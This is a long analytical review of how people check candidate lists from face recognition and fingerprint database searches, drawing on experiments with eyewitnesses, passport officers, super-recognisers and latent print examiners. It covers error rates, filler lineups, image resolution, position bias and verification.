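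Yuen made a similar calculation for three earlier studies in which people compared a face with ten photographs. When the right person was missing, people chose someone 21% to 33% of the time. If all ten were suspects, a chosen suspect would be the right person 70% to 77% of the time. If only one were a suspect, the other nine were fillers and the lineup was fair, the figure would be at least 95%. Both calculations use the same choices, so fillers can make a chosen suspect more likely to be the right person without making anyone better at recognising faces.

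### When the suspect came from a face search

Police who find a suspect by searching a database for the thief's face may then show the victim a lineup. The fillers in that lineup may not protect an innocent suspect. They work only if he looks no more like the thief than they do, and the search picked him out of thousands or millions of people because he looks like the thief.

Leads unrelated to appearance don't cause this problem. Fitzgerald compares face search with fingerprint evidence. If a print wrongly points to an innocent man, there is no reason to expect him to look like the culprit, so a witness has no special reason to choose him. Leads based on appearance, such as a composite sketch or a chance encounter in the street, carry the same danger as a face search. Thomas Haynesworth, whom a court later declared innocent, became a suspect after a victim saw him in the street and identified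 him. Four more victims then picked him from police lineups.

The 20-feature model gives an idea of the size of the risk. Suppose a search finds an innocent man who matches the culprit on 14 features, while the fillers, chosen from the witness's description, match on eight. His signal would then be about 1.34 standard deviations stronger than theirs on average. He would be the best match in the lineup about 56% of the time, instead of the 17% expected in a fair lineup.

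Colloff, Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that dissimilar fillers put innocent look-alikes at greater risk. They answer that anything that helps witnesses recognise the culprit, including good lighting, has this effect, and that nobody would hold lineups in dim light "to protect rare lookalikes". This is a good reply for ordinary suspects, but it is much weaker for suspects found by face search, because look-alikes aren't rare among them.

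The lineup experiment by Argueta and colleagues tested for this danger fairly directly. In a fair lineup of six, at most a sixth of witnesses (16.7%) should choose an innocent suspect, even if every witness chooses someone. With the largest database, students chose the search's top-ranked stranger 20.2% of the time, so he seems to have stood out, although the experiment used few men. The lower rates with the smaller databases don't show this, since a fair lineup could also produce them.

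A witness's choice from such a lineup therefore confirms the search less strongly than it seems to, although the witness may have seen things the camera missed. Wixted and Mickes estimate that about 97% of confident suspect choices in Houston would be correct if half the suspects were guilty. That estimate can't simply be applied to suspects found by face search, because their standard for a sound lineup requires the police to have an independent reason for suspecting the person. Police have nevertheless made arrests after lineups that included suspects found by face search.

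One possible remedy is to choose fillers the same way as the suspect. Yuen describes a suggestion by Wells that police run the image through a face search system in a different region. The people it returned would also resemble the culprit, and police could safely treat them as innocent if they had been far away at the time of the crime. Yuen calls for research on whether this would work in practice.

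### Putting fillers into face matching

Fillers could also help when an officer or examiner compares a suspect with a video image. Normally the examiner sees only one suspect, which suggests whom the police have in mind. The filler-control method hides the suspect among people known to be innocent. Quigley-McBride and Wells tried it with fingerprints in 2018 and, as Yuen reports, found fewer false matches to the innocent suspect and slightly fewer correct matches. The false matches dropped because participants' mistakes fell on the fillers, not because participants rejected the wrong prints more often.

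Yuen tested the method on faces with 541 students. Each student made 14 comparisons between a slightly blurred still from a crime video and a single mugshot, and 14 between a still and six mugshots. The culprit was present half the time. Students recognised the culprit, when present, in 83% of single comparisons but only 65% of lineups. When the culprit was absent, they wrongly accepted the single mugshot 20% of the time and chose someone from the lineup 59% of the time. Six independent comparisons with a 20% error rate would produce at least one false match 74% of the time, so the lineup's high error rate is not surprising.

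How much the fillers helped depends on how many of those wrong choices would be an innocent suspect. Yuen calculated the results under three assumptions about that number.

| Procedure | Innocent suspect chosen | Chosen suspects who were guilty |
|---|---|---|
| One mugshot | 20% | 82% |
| Six mugshots, all of suspects | 59% | 54% |
| Six mugshots, with the suspect among the plausible faces | 23% | 74% |
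| Six mugshots, with the suspect no more tempting than any filler | 10% | 85% |

The second row resembles a candidate list, and even confident choices there were often wrong. Of the choices students made with a confidence of at least 90 out of 100, only 71% were correct, compared with 90% for single comparisons.

Lineups do better in the last row, but by only three points and with many fewer hits. That result also depends on perfectly fair lineups, and Yuen's weren't. Although research assistants had picked fillers who resembled the culprit, students' choices clustered on some faces, and the average lineup had only about three plausible options. The third row is adjusted for this, and it shows that an innocent suspect was slightly safer when shown alone. A suspect found by face search would probably be one of the plausible faces, so the third row is more realistic for police work than the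 last.

Eyewitness results may not fully apply to reviewers, because a witness relies on memory while a reviewer can see both images. Reviewers therefore make fewer mistaken choices that fillers could draw away from an innocent suspect. In one eyewitness experiment that Yuen cites, adding fillers cut choices of the innocent suspect from 42% to 10%, and hits rose slightly, from 62% to 68%. In Yuen's experiment, choices of the innocent suspect fell from 20% to 10% under the most favourable assumption, while hits dropped by 18 points. An older meta-analysis of eyewitness studies found a fall closer to Yuen's, from 23% to 10%. Fillers might also help more in real investigations than they did with students, because an officer who knows that a lone suspect has a criminal record may be more inclined to see a match.

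People still tend to choose someone even when both images are in view. Yuen's students chose a face in 59% of the lineups without the culprit, slightly more often than people in the 2016 experiment by Colloff and colleagues, who had only their memory of a short video. The two experiments used different faces, so the comparison is rough.

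## Experiments with candidate lists from face search software

Yuen's research assistants chose the mugshots for the lineups by eye. Working reviewers get lists from software that searches a whole database for the closest faces, which should make their choice harder. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) was the first published test of people on lists of this kind. It used real passport photographs, and some of the participants check such lists for a living.

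### Passport officers and lists of eight faces

The Australian Passport Office compares each new applicant's photograph with its existing passport photographs, in case the applicant already holds a passport under another name. An officer then checks the closest faces. To imitate this task, White and colleagues used photographs of people who had agreed to their use in research, and treated these people as the applicants. The office's software searched more than a million passport images for the eight strangers it scored as most similar to each applicant. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring stranger with an earlier passport photograph of the applicant. They shuffled the faces so that position was no clue to the answer, and they hid the scores. Participants had to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was absent.

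In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists. They were right on 45.1% of lists for adults, 41.1% for adolescents and 39.0% for children. The two photographs of an adult were nearly ten years apart on average, compared with about six years for a child, but children's faces change faster.

The second experiment included passport staff and allowed 18 seconds per list. The 24 reviewers, who check an average of 60 lists a day, got 48.1% right. A group of 48 untrained students and members of the public got 47.6%. Seven examiners, who investigate suspected fraud and some of whom give evidence in court, got 69.1%.

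The reviewers' score of just under 50% is worse than they would have got by rejecting every list without looking. Half of the lists didn't contain the applicant, so rejecting them all would have scored exactly 50%, while catching no fraud. To score less than that, the reviewers must have had a false alarm rate higher than their hit rate, so when they picked a face, it was usually the wrong one. White (2018), in *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers*, says that the average person in the 2015 study chose the wrong person 40% of the time. Since people made errors on about half of the lists, roughly four errors in five were wrong choices and the rest were misses.

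The examiners were better mainly at rejecting wrong faces. Their false alarm rate was about 25 percentage points lower than that of the other two groups, their misidentification rate about 20 points lower and their hit rate about 18 points higher. They missed applicants who were on the list about as often as the other groups did.

Practice alone didn't seem to help. The reviewers had worked at the passport office for between two months and 26 years, and those with longer service were no more accurate. The same was true of the examiners. One plausible reason is that reviewers seldom find out when they are wrong, whereas feedback has improved face matching in other experiments. Individual scores among the staff ranged from 20% to 85%, so accuracy depended heavily on who checked a list.

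The examiners' advantage could come from training, from discussing cases with colleagues or from natural ability, since people who are good at the work may be more likely to stay in it. The experiment couldn't separate these causes, and seven people is a small group. The experiment may also have understated the examiners' skill, because 18 seconds for eight candidates is little more than two seconds each. In another test, with single pairs of faces, examiners did no better than students when they had two seconds but outperformed them when they had 30.

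The lists were harder than earlier tests. In an older experiment with ten-face arrays, people made errors 30% of the time, but the photographs of each person were taken only minutes apart. Ageing explains some of the extra errors but not the false alarms, because a target-absent list contains no older photograph of the applicant. White and colleagues think the software made the task harder by finding closer look-alikes in a much larger collection.

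One unexpected result fits this explanation. Participants were more accurate with non-Caucasian applicants (52.3%) than with Caucasian ones (48.1%), the reverse of what earlier studies of other-race faces had found. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had far more faces to search for Caucasian look-alikes. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison and offer the explanation only as a possibility.

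### The missing machine-alone score

The passport experiment can't show whether the reviewers made the system better or worse, because it has no score for the software alone. The researchers put the applicant's earlier photograph on the list themselves, whether or not the software would have found it. Software that always accepted its top candidate could have been right on at most half the lists, the ones that contained the applicant. Software with a sensible threshold might have done much better.

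White and colleagues suggest halving the software's benchmark score to estimate the accuracy of the software and reviewer together, but this is too rough. The score is the share of people in the database whom the software lists. To estimate the share that the software and reviewer would find together, we should multiply the score by the reviewers' hit rate, not by the 48.1%, which also counts correct rejections.

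*Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) measured the accuracy of a simulated face recognition system alone as well as that of people using it, but with single pairs of faces rather than candidate lists. The system's help made people more accurate, but they still consistently did worse than the system alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs that people usually judge well, and they overruled many of its correct answers.

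The passport experiment also differed from the real job in how often the lists contained a match. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. At 60 lists a day, a reviewer would see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days, and the applicant's earlier photograph wouldn't always be on the list. If the reviewer chose a wrong face on 40% of lists, about 160 honest applicants would come under suspicion for every fraudulent application.

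A passport office could hardly work like that, so reviewers probably reject lists more readily at work than they did in the experiment, and miss more fraud as a result. This fits with experiments on identity checks, in which people are worse at detecting mismatched photographs when mismatches are rare. Telling people whether they were right may not help, since in one set of experiments it made the effect of rarity stronger.

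### How long the list should be

Police lists are often longer than eight faces. In *Humans and algorithms for facial recognition*, Heyer, Semmler and Hendrickson (2018) tested how list length affected inexperienced reviewers and then experienced ones. In both groups, lists of 100 faces led to more false alarms, fewer hits, lower confidence and slower answers than shorter lists.

A longer list should produce more false alarms, because every extra face is another chance to make a mistake. The drop in hits is more worrying, because the main reason for showing a longer list is to find more of the right people. The response times suggest that errors often arise when people search without success and end up guessing. Correct answers tended to be quick, so a choice made after a long search probably deserves less trust.

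A longer list is still more likely to contain the right person, and the two effects pull against each other:

share of targets found = P(target is on the list) × P(reviewer picks the target, if listed)

If a list of eight contains the target 90% of the time, and the reviewer picks the target 60% of the time when it is there, the software and reviewer together find 54% of targets. With a list of 100 that always contained the target, they would find fewer if the extra length lowered the reviewer's hit rate from 60% to below 54%.

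With a poor probe, the longer list has more to offer. If a list of eight contained the target only 40% of the time and a list of 100 did so 70% of the time, the reviewer's hit rate could fall from 60% to about 34% before the longer list found fewer targets. (All these rates are invented, and neither calculation counts the extra false alarms.)

Some police lists are longer still. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) describes the search that led to the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit. Two programs searched about 49 million images, and each returned 243 candidates. An expired driving licence photograph of Williams was ninth on one list, so a list of eight would have left him out.

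His current licence photograph was also in the database but appeared on neither list. Under the check Bhatta and colleagues proposed, which looks at where a candidate's other photographs rank, its absence would have been a warning that he was the wrong man. The analyst noted that the probe was of poor quality but still found several features that seemed to match.

### When the probe has too few pixels

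Merino and colleagues tested how well people judge faces in low-resolution images. They measured resolution by the number of pixels between the pupils. According to guidance they cite, face recognition software typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels.

One hundred untrained students and university employees judged 320 pairs of photographs. One photograph in each pair was a clear mugshot. The researchers had shrunk the other until the pupils were 5 to 30 pixels apart, then enlarged it for display. In half of the pairs, both photographs showed the same man. To imitate the difficulty of a candidate list, the researchers used the face recognition algorithm ArcFace to choose pairs of different men with high similarity scores and pairs of the same man with low ones. Participants had 15 seconds to answer yes, probably yes, unsure, probably not or no. ArcFace then classified the same pairs using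 a fixed threshold.

| Pixels between the pupils | People: correct | People: average certainty | ArcFace: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

Participants' certainty was a poor guide to their accuracy. Between 30 pixels and 10, the share of correct answers fell by more than 15 points, but certainty fell by only about two points. Asking participants how sure they were would have given an investigator little warning that they had started to guess.

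The 35.9% in the last row counts every "unsure" answer as incorrect, so it can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from a coin toss. An "unsure" answer also counted as zero certainty, so an average certainty of 70.7% means that at most 29.3% of answers were "unsure". The other answers were therefore right at most about 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

These results offer little support for the common argument that human reviewers can take over when the software struggles, at least when the reviewers are untrained. ArcFace was far more accurate than untrained people at 10 pixels or more, and neither was useful at 5 pixels. At 5 pixels, ArcFace also accepted about two-thirds of the pairs of different men as matches, so a search with a probe image of that resolution could return strangers with high scores.

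The test was small, with only 64 pairs at each resolution, and artificial in some ways. Shrunken mugshots still have the front-facing pose and even lighting that security footage often lacks, and participants judged pairs, while a reviewer works through a whole list.

Trained examiners do much better when images show enough detail. Merino and colleagues describe an earlier test by Norell and colleagues in which examiners compared studio photographs with surveillance images. Their accuracy was 94% to 99% with the best surveillance images and 45% to 54% with the worst. Breeden (2026), in *The ears have it in NIST’s facial recognition research*, reports that examiners can often identify someone from one or two facial features, but this skill is of little use if the image is too coarse to show them.

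Police could refuse to search poor-quality probe images, but it is hard to know where to set the cutoff. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports on tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency in which software sometimes matched images with poor quality scores. A strict quality filter would therefore discard some usable probes.

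### Newer software and closer look-alikes

Face search software has improved a lot since the passport experiment. White and colleagues used a program that had put the right person among its top eight candidates in about 90% of searches of 1.6 million mugshots, in a benchmark of the time. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* found that by 2019 the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in about 0.1% of searches, using good photographs of 12 million people.

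In 2024, NEC's software had a miss rate of 0.15% in NIST's one-to-many test, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its software ranked first in NIST's mugshot searches of 12 million people. In searches matching visa photographs with border photographs, the software's error rate was more than 40% lower than its 2025 entry's. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that accuracy gaps between vendors are narrowing.

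The lowest error rates come from good photographs. Even in 2019, NIST found that for at least 5% of images, the scores were too weak to separate right matches from wrong ones, so a person had to decide. As software improves, reviewers may matter mainly in these harder cases.

Better software may also find closer look-alikes, which could lead reviewers to choose the wrong face more often. The whole system could still improve, because a better algorithm also lists the right person more often. Suppose a police force runs the same 100 searches with an older and a newer algorithm. All the searches are for people in the database, and reviewers do somewhat worse on each of the newer algorithm's lists.

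| Illustrative results of 100 searches | Older algorithm | Newer algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Lists that contain the target | 80 | 98 |
| Reviewer's hit rate on those lists | 60% | 55% |
| Reviewer's misidentification rate on those lists | 15% | 20% |
| Hits | 48 | about 54 |
| Misidentifications | 12 | about 20 |

With these invented numbers, the newer algorithm leads to about six more hits and eight more misidentifications. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a wrong lead does compared with a missed one.

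When the person searched for isn't in the database, the newer algorithm can't find more correct matches to offset any closer look-alikes it returns. It can help in these searches only if a threshold lets it return an empty list. That approach worked well with good photographs in the National Physical Laboratory's test of Idemia's software.

### How examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms compare

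Seven super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces without any training, later took the passport test and still got about a quarter of the lists wrong. Their 76% accuracy was higher than the examiners' 69%, but both groups were so small that the difference could easily be due to chance.

A larger comparison used 20 difficult pairs of faces from a 2018 proficiency test run by the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes. It measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen pair showing the same person would be rated higher than a randomly chosen pair showing different people, so guessing would score 50%.

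| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 106 novices | 76.2% |
| 10 algorithms | 87.6% |
| 37 super-recognisers | 88.0% |
| 16 examiners | 91.0% |
| 19 forensic laboratories, answering as teams | 97.4% |

The differences between the algorithms, super-recognisers and examiners could be due to chance. The algorithms were open-source programs that are now several years old, so current software might well do better.

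Examiners and super-recognisers made different kinds of mistakes. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were highly confident claims that two different people were the same person, while the examiners made no such errors. The examiners also answered "inconclusive" about 9% of the time, which the super-recognisers almost never did. The examiners were more cautious but slower, averaging 8.7 hours for the whole test compared with 1.1 hours for the super-recognisers. A confident false match is especially likely to mislead a detective, so somebody else still needs to check any promising candidate a super-recogniser finds.

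The same test gives some reason to hope that people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. Among pairs of photographs of different people, those that the algorithms rated more similar tended to look less alike to people. If this were generally true, reviewers could easily reject many of the strangers that software puts on a list. But the test had only seven such pairs, and the many wrong choices in the passport experiment show that software often lists strangers whom people also mistake for the person they are looking for.

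Averaging the ratings of human experts and algorithms produced accuracies between 92% and 99%, nearly always higher than averaging people alone or algorithms alone. The experts and algorithms rated every pair of faces independently of each other. A reviewer with a candidate list can't add as much independent judgement, because the software has already selected which faces the reviewer sees.

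## Tests of fingerprint examiners on database search results

Fingerprint examiners also start from a list of the closest entries that software could find in a database. The probe is usually a latent print, the partial and often smudged mark that a finger leaves on a surface, and the database holds clearer prints from known people. Examiners typically compare the top 10 to 20 candidates by hand, according to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* (Gibb and Riemen, 2023). In tests, they accepted far fewer wrong candidates than passport reviewers did, but also failed to identify many of the right ones.

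### What an examiner can conclude

An examiner first looks at the latent print alone and sets it aside as "no value" if it has too little detail. Otherwise, the examiner compares it with a candidate's print and reaches one of three conclusions, as defined in *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* (Aggadi, Coon and Busey, 2025). An identification means the details agree so well that the examiner wouldn't expect to find them arranged that way on another finger. An exclusion means the examiner considers the chance of a common source negligible. An inconclusive decision means the prints support neither conclusion. The United States has no national rule for how much agreement is enough, so examiners develop their own thresholds.

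"No value" and "inconclusive" answers make error rates hard to compare because neither is plainly right or wrong. An examiner who calls every difficult pair inconclusive will have no recorded errors on those pairs. Including these answers in the denominator also lowers the reported error rate. In a handwriting comparison example from Kukucka (2022), *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, examiners made 114 false matches in 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. The rate rises to 3.6% if we count only the 3,166 decisions that weren't inconclusive.

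### Error rates for single pairs

The first large test was Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues' *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011). In it, 169 examiners each received about 100 pairs of prints and had several weeks to finish. The pairs were drawn from 520 that came from the same finger and 224 that didn't. The non-matching pairs were difficult ones from searches of an FBI database covering 58 million people.

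The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching pairs, a rate of 0.1%. That count leaves out comparisons in which the examiner thought the latent print too poor to identify anyone. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of matching pairs, and 85% of examiners made this error at least once. Yet 65% said they knew of no wrong exclusion they had made since their training. Like passport reviewers, they seem to get little feedback on the matches they miss.

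The examiners had rated only two of the six comparisons that produced false identifications as difficult, so their difficulty ratings gave little warning of the errors. Four of the five latent prints involved came from galvanised metal, where the ridges often appeared light instead of dark.

The FBI has since moved to a larger system, Next Generation Identification, which can return much closer look-alikes. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) used it to find pairs for a new test of 156 examiners in 2022, reported in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*. Each examiner received 20 matching pairs and 80 non-matching ones. The researchers didn't tell them the proportion, according to To and Cuellar (2026) in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*. The examiners gave 14,224 responses.

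| Response | Matching pairs | Non-matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value | 15.8% | 17.2% |

If we count only definite conclusions, the false identification rate rises to about 0.3% and the wrong exclusion rate to 6.3%. Either way, an identification was strong evidence. Examiners were about 300 times as likely to identify a matching pair as a non-matching one, so an identification would multiply the odds of a match by the same factor. Approval by the imaginary reviewer who accepted most of the machine's suggestions would multiply them by only 1.36.

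One participant made most of the false identifications. The rounded figures imply that this person wrongly called more than 10% of the non-matching pairs matches, while the other 155 examiners together had a rate of about 0.1% or less. The average error rate can therefore be close to a typical examiner's but far from that of the examiner who handles a particular case.

Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the newer system's closer look-alikes had raised the rate of false identifications. They suggest that some agencies' precautions for these searches may be working. However, the earlier rate is based on only six errors, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest rise. In both studies, examiners saw one pair at a time, without a ranked list.

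### Pairs that mislead many examiners

Examiners make far more errors on some pairs than these averages suggest. For *Fingerprint Error Rate on Close Non-Matches (CNMs)*, Koehler and Liu (2020) included two close non-match pairs in a compulsory proficiency test for 125 fingerprint agencies. Close non-matches are prints from different fingers that share many features and differ in few. According to Duke Law's *Fingerprint error rate on close non-matches* (2020), 17 of 107 agencies (15.9%) made a false identification on one pair, and 27 of 96 (28.1%) on the other. Even if we divide by all 125 agencies, the rates are 13.6% and 21.6%.

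The difference is mainly due to how the researchers chose the pairs. The two American studies used a variety of difficult search results as their non-matching pairs, while Koehler and Liu wanted especially deceptive ones. According to Eldridge and colleagues, 11 of 124 examiners had wrongly called one of Koehler and Liu's pairs a match in an earlier study, and 3 of 29 had done so in another, so that pair was almost certain to produce a high error rate.

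The participants also differed. Koehler and Liu tested Chinese agencies, while most of the evidence for the low rates comes from individual American examiners. This might explain part of the gap, but the reused pair had misled about 9% of the examiners in the first of those earlier studies, far above 0.2%.

The low and high rates are compatible. If one in every hundred non-matching pairs were as deceptive as Koehler and Liu's, and examiners never made a mistake on the other 99, the overall false identification rate would be about 0.2%, the same as in the 2022 test. That test contained only 151 different non-matching pairs, so it might have included very few or none of the most deceptive ones.

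An identification is much weaker evidence of a match when the candidate is this close. If examiners identified 62.6% of matching pairs but also wrongly identified 28.1% of such look-alikes, an identification would multiply the odds of a match by only about two. This is a rough illustration, because the two rates come from different groups of examiners. A detective who reads "identification" in a report can't tell whether the examiner was comparing prints this similar.

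Eldridge and colleagues found that examiners' training and proficiency tests rarely include close non-matches, partly because they take so long to find. To find more, the researchers collected about 5,500 marks from 100 volunteers and had police agencies search for look-alikes. Ten experts first picked areas of skin that seemed likely to produce look-alikes, such as places where many ridges end in the same direction. They also preferred areas near a small, ambiguous feature, because such a feature had contributed to the FBI's misidentification of Brandon Mayfield.

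### How a candidate's position affects the decision

*Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) tested whether examiners favour the candidates at the top of a list, which tests of single pairs can't show. Each of 23 examiners received 160 lists of 15 candidates as part of their normal casework, for a total of 3,680 lists and 55,200 comparisons.

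In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) placed the matching print first, last or close to one end of the lists that contained it. Its position affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive, and the effect was stronger when they spent less time on the comparison. False identifications were more common at the top of the list, and examiners made them even when the matching print was further down.

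The effect on misses is the easier of the two to interpret. The researchers chose where to put the matching print, so its position did not depend on how closely it resembled the latent print. If examiners treated matching prints differently at the top and bottom of the list, the position must have influenced them.

False identifications at the top of the list are harder to explain, because search software normally puts the closest look-alikes there. Even examiners who ignored rank would make more mistakes near the top, because those prints are harder to reject. To separate the effect of rank from the effect of similarity, an experimenter has to change the positions of the wrong candidates as well as the right one.

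*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes the experiment by Dror and Wertheim's team as randomising the order of the search results, and reports that a print's position affected how long examiners spent on it. If the order was fully random, close look-alikes would be just as likely to appear at the bottom, so the extra errors at the top would be due to position. However, the team's two reports mention moving only the matching print. If the other candidates kept their original order, resemblance could account for some of the errors. The evidence that position causes misses is therefore firmer than the evidence that it causes false identifications.

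Gibb and Riemen worry that if 95% of hits are at rank 1, examiners will pay less attention to the lower candidates or skip them. That would be understandable, but the 95% covers only searches that ended in a hit, so it gives no reason to trust the top candidate when the person who left the print isn't on the list.

### Hidden tests in Houston

Casework records show that examiners differ in how often they find a possible match in the lists they receive. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, searched for 11,812 latent prints in 2018. Its examiners found a possible match for about 21% of them, according to *Latent Print Comparison and Examiner Conclusions* from CSAFE, a forensic statistics centre based at Iowa State University. Of the 17 examiners, one found possible matches in 13.3% of searches and another in 27.1%. The choice of database mattered even more. Searches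 of the county and federal systems were nearly five times as likely to produce a possible match as searches of the state system.

These records don't show whose decisions were correct. The examiner with the higher rate could have been better at finding true matches or more willing to accept wrong ones, and might also have had easier prints. To measure accuracy, the laboratory adds test cases with known answers to its ordinary work, and its analysts don't know which cases are tests. It has extended this programme to fingerprints (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016).

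Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021) analysed 376 latent prints from about two and a half years of blind proficiency tests in *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*. Examiners judged 92% of the prints good enough to search for in the database. When the source was in the database, the candidate list included it only 41.7% of the time. The examiners made no false identifications. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025) reports that they missed the source only twice when the software had listed it.

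This is the closest fingerprint equivalent to the passport experiment's target-absent lists. About 346 prints were searched. Even if the database contained the source of every print, about 200 searches would have returned lists without it, and examiners accepted nobody from any of those lists. With no errors in 200 lists, the underlying false alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, compared with the passport experiment, where the average person chose a wrong face on about 40% of lists.

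Review by examiners this careful adds a lot, because the software alone would often be wrong. In the 2022 test, examiners declined to identify 99.8% of the non-matching pairs and 37.4% of the matching ones. If we treat these as a fix rate and a break rate, review would raise accuracy unless the software's top candidate was right more than about 73% of the time. Houston's software listed the source at all in only 41.7% of searches, so its top candidate was right much less often than that threshold. When Thompson and colleagues wrote their 2017 report for the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), no study had directly tested software against examiners on latent prints, although practitioners generally thought examiners were better.

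Examiners couldn't correct searches in which the software left the source off the list. CSAFE reports that they found no match for 41% of the test prints even though the source was in the database. Examiners reached the correct conclusion for 67.7% of good prints but only 31.0% of the worst ones.

The wording of the result can hide the source of such an error. CSAFE describes "no association" as meaning that the print isn't a potential match with any known print in the database, but the examiner has compared it only with the candidates on the list. If the software has left out the right person, this wording makes the omission look like an examiner's finding that the person isn't on file. Human review can therefore launder a miss as well as a false match, even when the examiner has made no mistake.

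### Does a second examiner catch the error?

At the time of the 2011 study, professional guidelines required a second examiner to verify every identification but made checks of exclusions optional. The results suggested that blind verification would work well, because no two examiners made the same false identification. No two examiners made the same false identification in the 2022 test either.

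Wrong exclusions are more likely to get past a second examiner. If each examiner wrongly excluded 7.5% of matching pairs independently, two examiners would both exclude the same pair 0.56% of the time. Ulery and colleagues estimated the actual figure at 0.85%, which is higher because examiners are more likely to err on some pairs than on others. That would still be far below 7.5%, but blind checks of every exclusion would take a lot of extra work.

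A blind check could fail on close non-matches in the same way, because a resemblance that misleads the first examiner can also mislead a second who doesn't know the first one's conclusion. In Koehler and Liu's test, 27 agencies made the same false identification on one pair. If individual examiners made that mistake as often as the agencies did, an independent second examiner would confirm the first one's false identification more than a quarter of the time.

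The evidence is mixed on whether examiners catch their own errors when they look again. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested examiners after several months without telling them they had seen the prints before. The examiners repeated none of four false identifications but 30% of their wrong exclusions. In a larger set of errors from another study, examiners repeated 31% of their own false identifications.

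That study was Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff's *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (2014). In its first stages, 109 examiners compared latent prints with full sets of finger and palm prints from three people at a time. They made 42 false identifications, a rate of 3.0%. This is much higher than in the single-pair tests, perhaps because each decision involved many more possible fingers. Pacheco and colleagues also think many of the errors were clerical, but they couldn't be certain.

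They then sent some of the conclusions to other examiners to check. In some cases, they showed the verifier two earlier conclusions and asked for another verification.

| Result of verification | Ordinary verification | Verifier saw two earlier conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed a correct identification | 94.2% | 73.0% |
| Confirmed a false identification | 0% | 3.5% |

The rise from 0% to 3.5% is weak evidence of a real difference, because the ordinary verifiers checked only 17 false identifications. Their true rate of confirming them could have been as high as about 16%. If many of the original errors were clerical, they would also have been easier to catch than a close non-match mistaken for a match. The drop in correct confirmations is larger, but the two conditions used different sets of latent prints, and one set might have been harder.

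An earlier experiment that tested the influence of a colleague's opinion more directly also found greater caution. In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) asked 43 fingerprint experts to judge the same six comparisons. Sixteen saw a worksheet and an official report supposedly from an internationally recognised expert, twelve saw conclusions supposedly from a competent examiner, and fifteen saw no earlier opinion. Experts who saw an opinion became more reluctant to make an identification. In a later presentation, *Issues of Bias and Statistics*, Langenburg concluded that examiners resist pressure towards a false identification fairly well, but are much easier to push towards a wrong exclusion or an inconclusive decision.

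These experiments give little sign that verifiers approve a false match because a colleague has made one. But in real casework, several examiners have agreed on the same wrong answer. Langenburg's presentation cites a 2004 collection of 22 known errors, nine of which involved three or more examiners. We can't estimate from this collection how often verification fails, because errors that a verifier catches rarely become public.

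Verifiers may also face more pressure in ordinary offices than in experiments, where participants don't have to work with the person they disagree with. Gibb and Riemen describe a first examiner who calls a case an easy identification when handing it over, and junior staff who hesitate to contradict a respected senior colleague.

### Why examiners accept so few wrong candidates

Training probably explains part of the gap between fingerprint examiners and face reviewers. Langenburg and colleagues also gave their six comparisons to 86 medical students, twice the number of experts. The students made 46 errors and the experts made four, so the students made roughly six times as many errors per person. But training can't explain the whole gap, because the specialist examiners in the passport experiment still got about 31% of their lists wrong.

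In *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners*, examiners also required stronger evidence than trained novices did before calling two prints a match. Ulery and colleagues observe that the profession considers a false identification more serious than a wrong exclusion. Tests of palm prints reflect the same priority, with *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019* reporting a false identification rate of 0.7% and a wrong exclusion rate of 9.5%.

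Being allowed to answer "inconclusive" makes it easier for examiners to act on that caution. If the examiners in the 2022 test had been forced to decide, and half of their inconclusive answers on non-matching pairs had become identifications, the false identification rate would have risen from 0.2% to nearly 7%. This assumption is pessimistic, since a cautious examiner would turn most of those answers into exclusions. Passport reviewers had no "inconclusive" option, but they could always avoid picking a face by saying that the applicant was absent.

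They had far less time, only 18 seconds per list, whereas Ulery and colleagues gave examiners weeks for about 100 pairs. Dror and Wertheim's finding that position mattered more in quicker comparisons also suggests that haste makes examiners rely more on the list.

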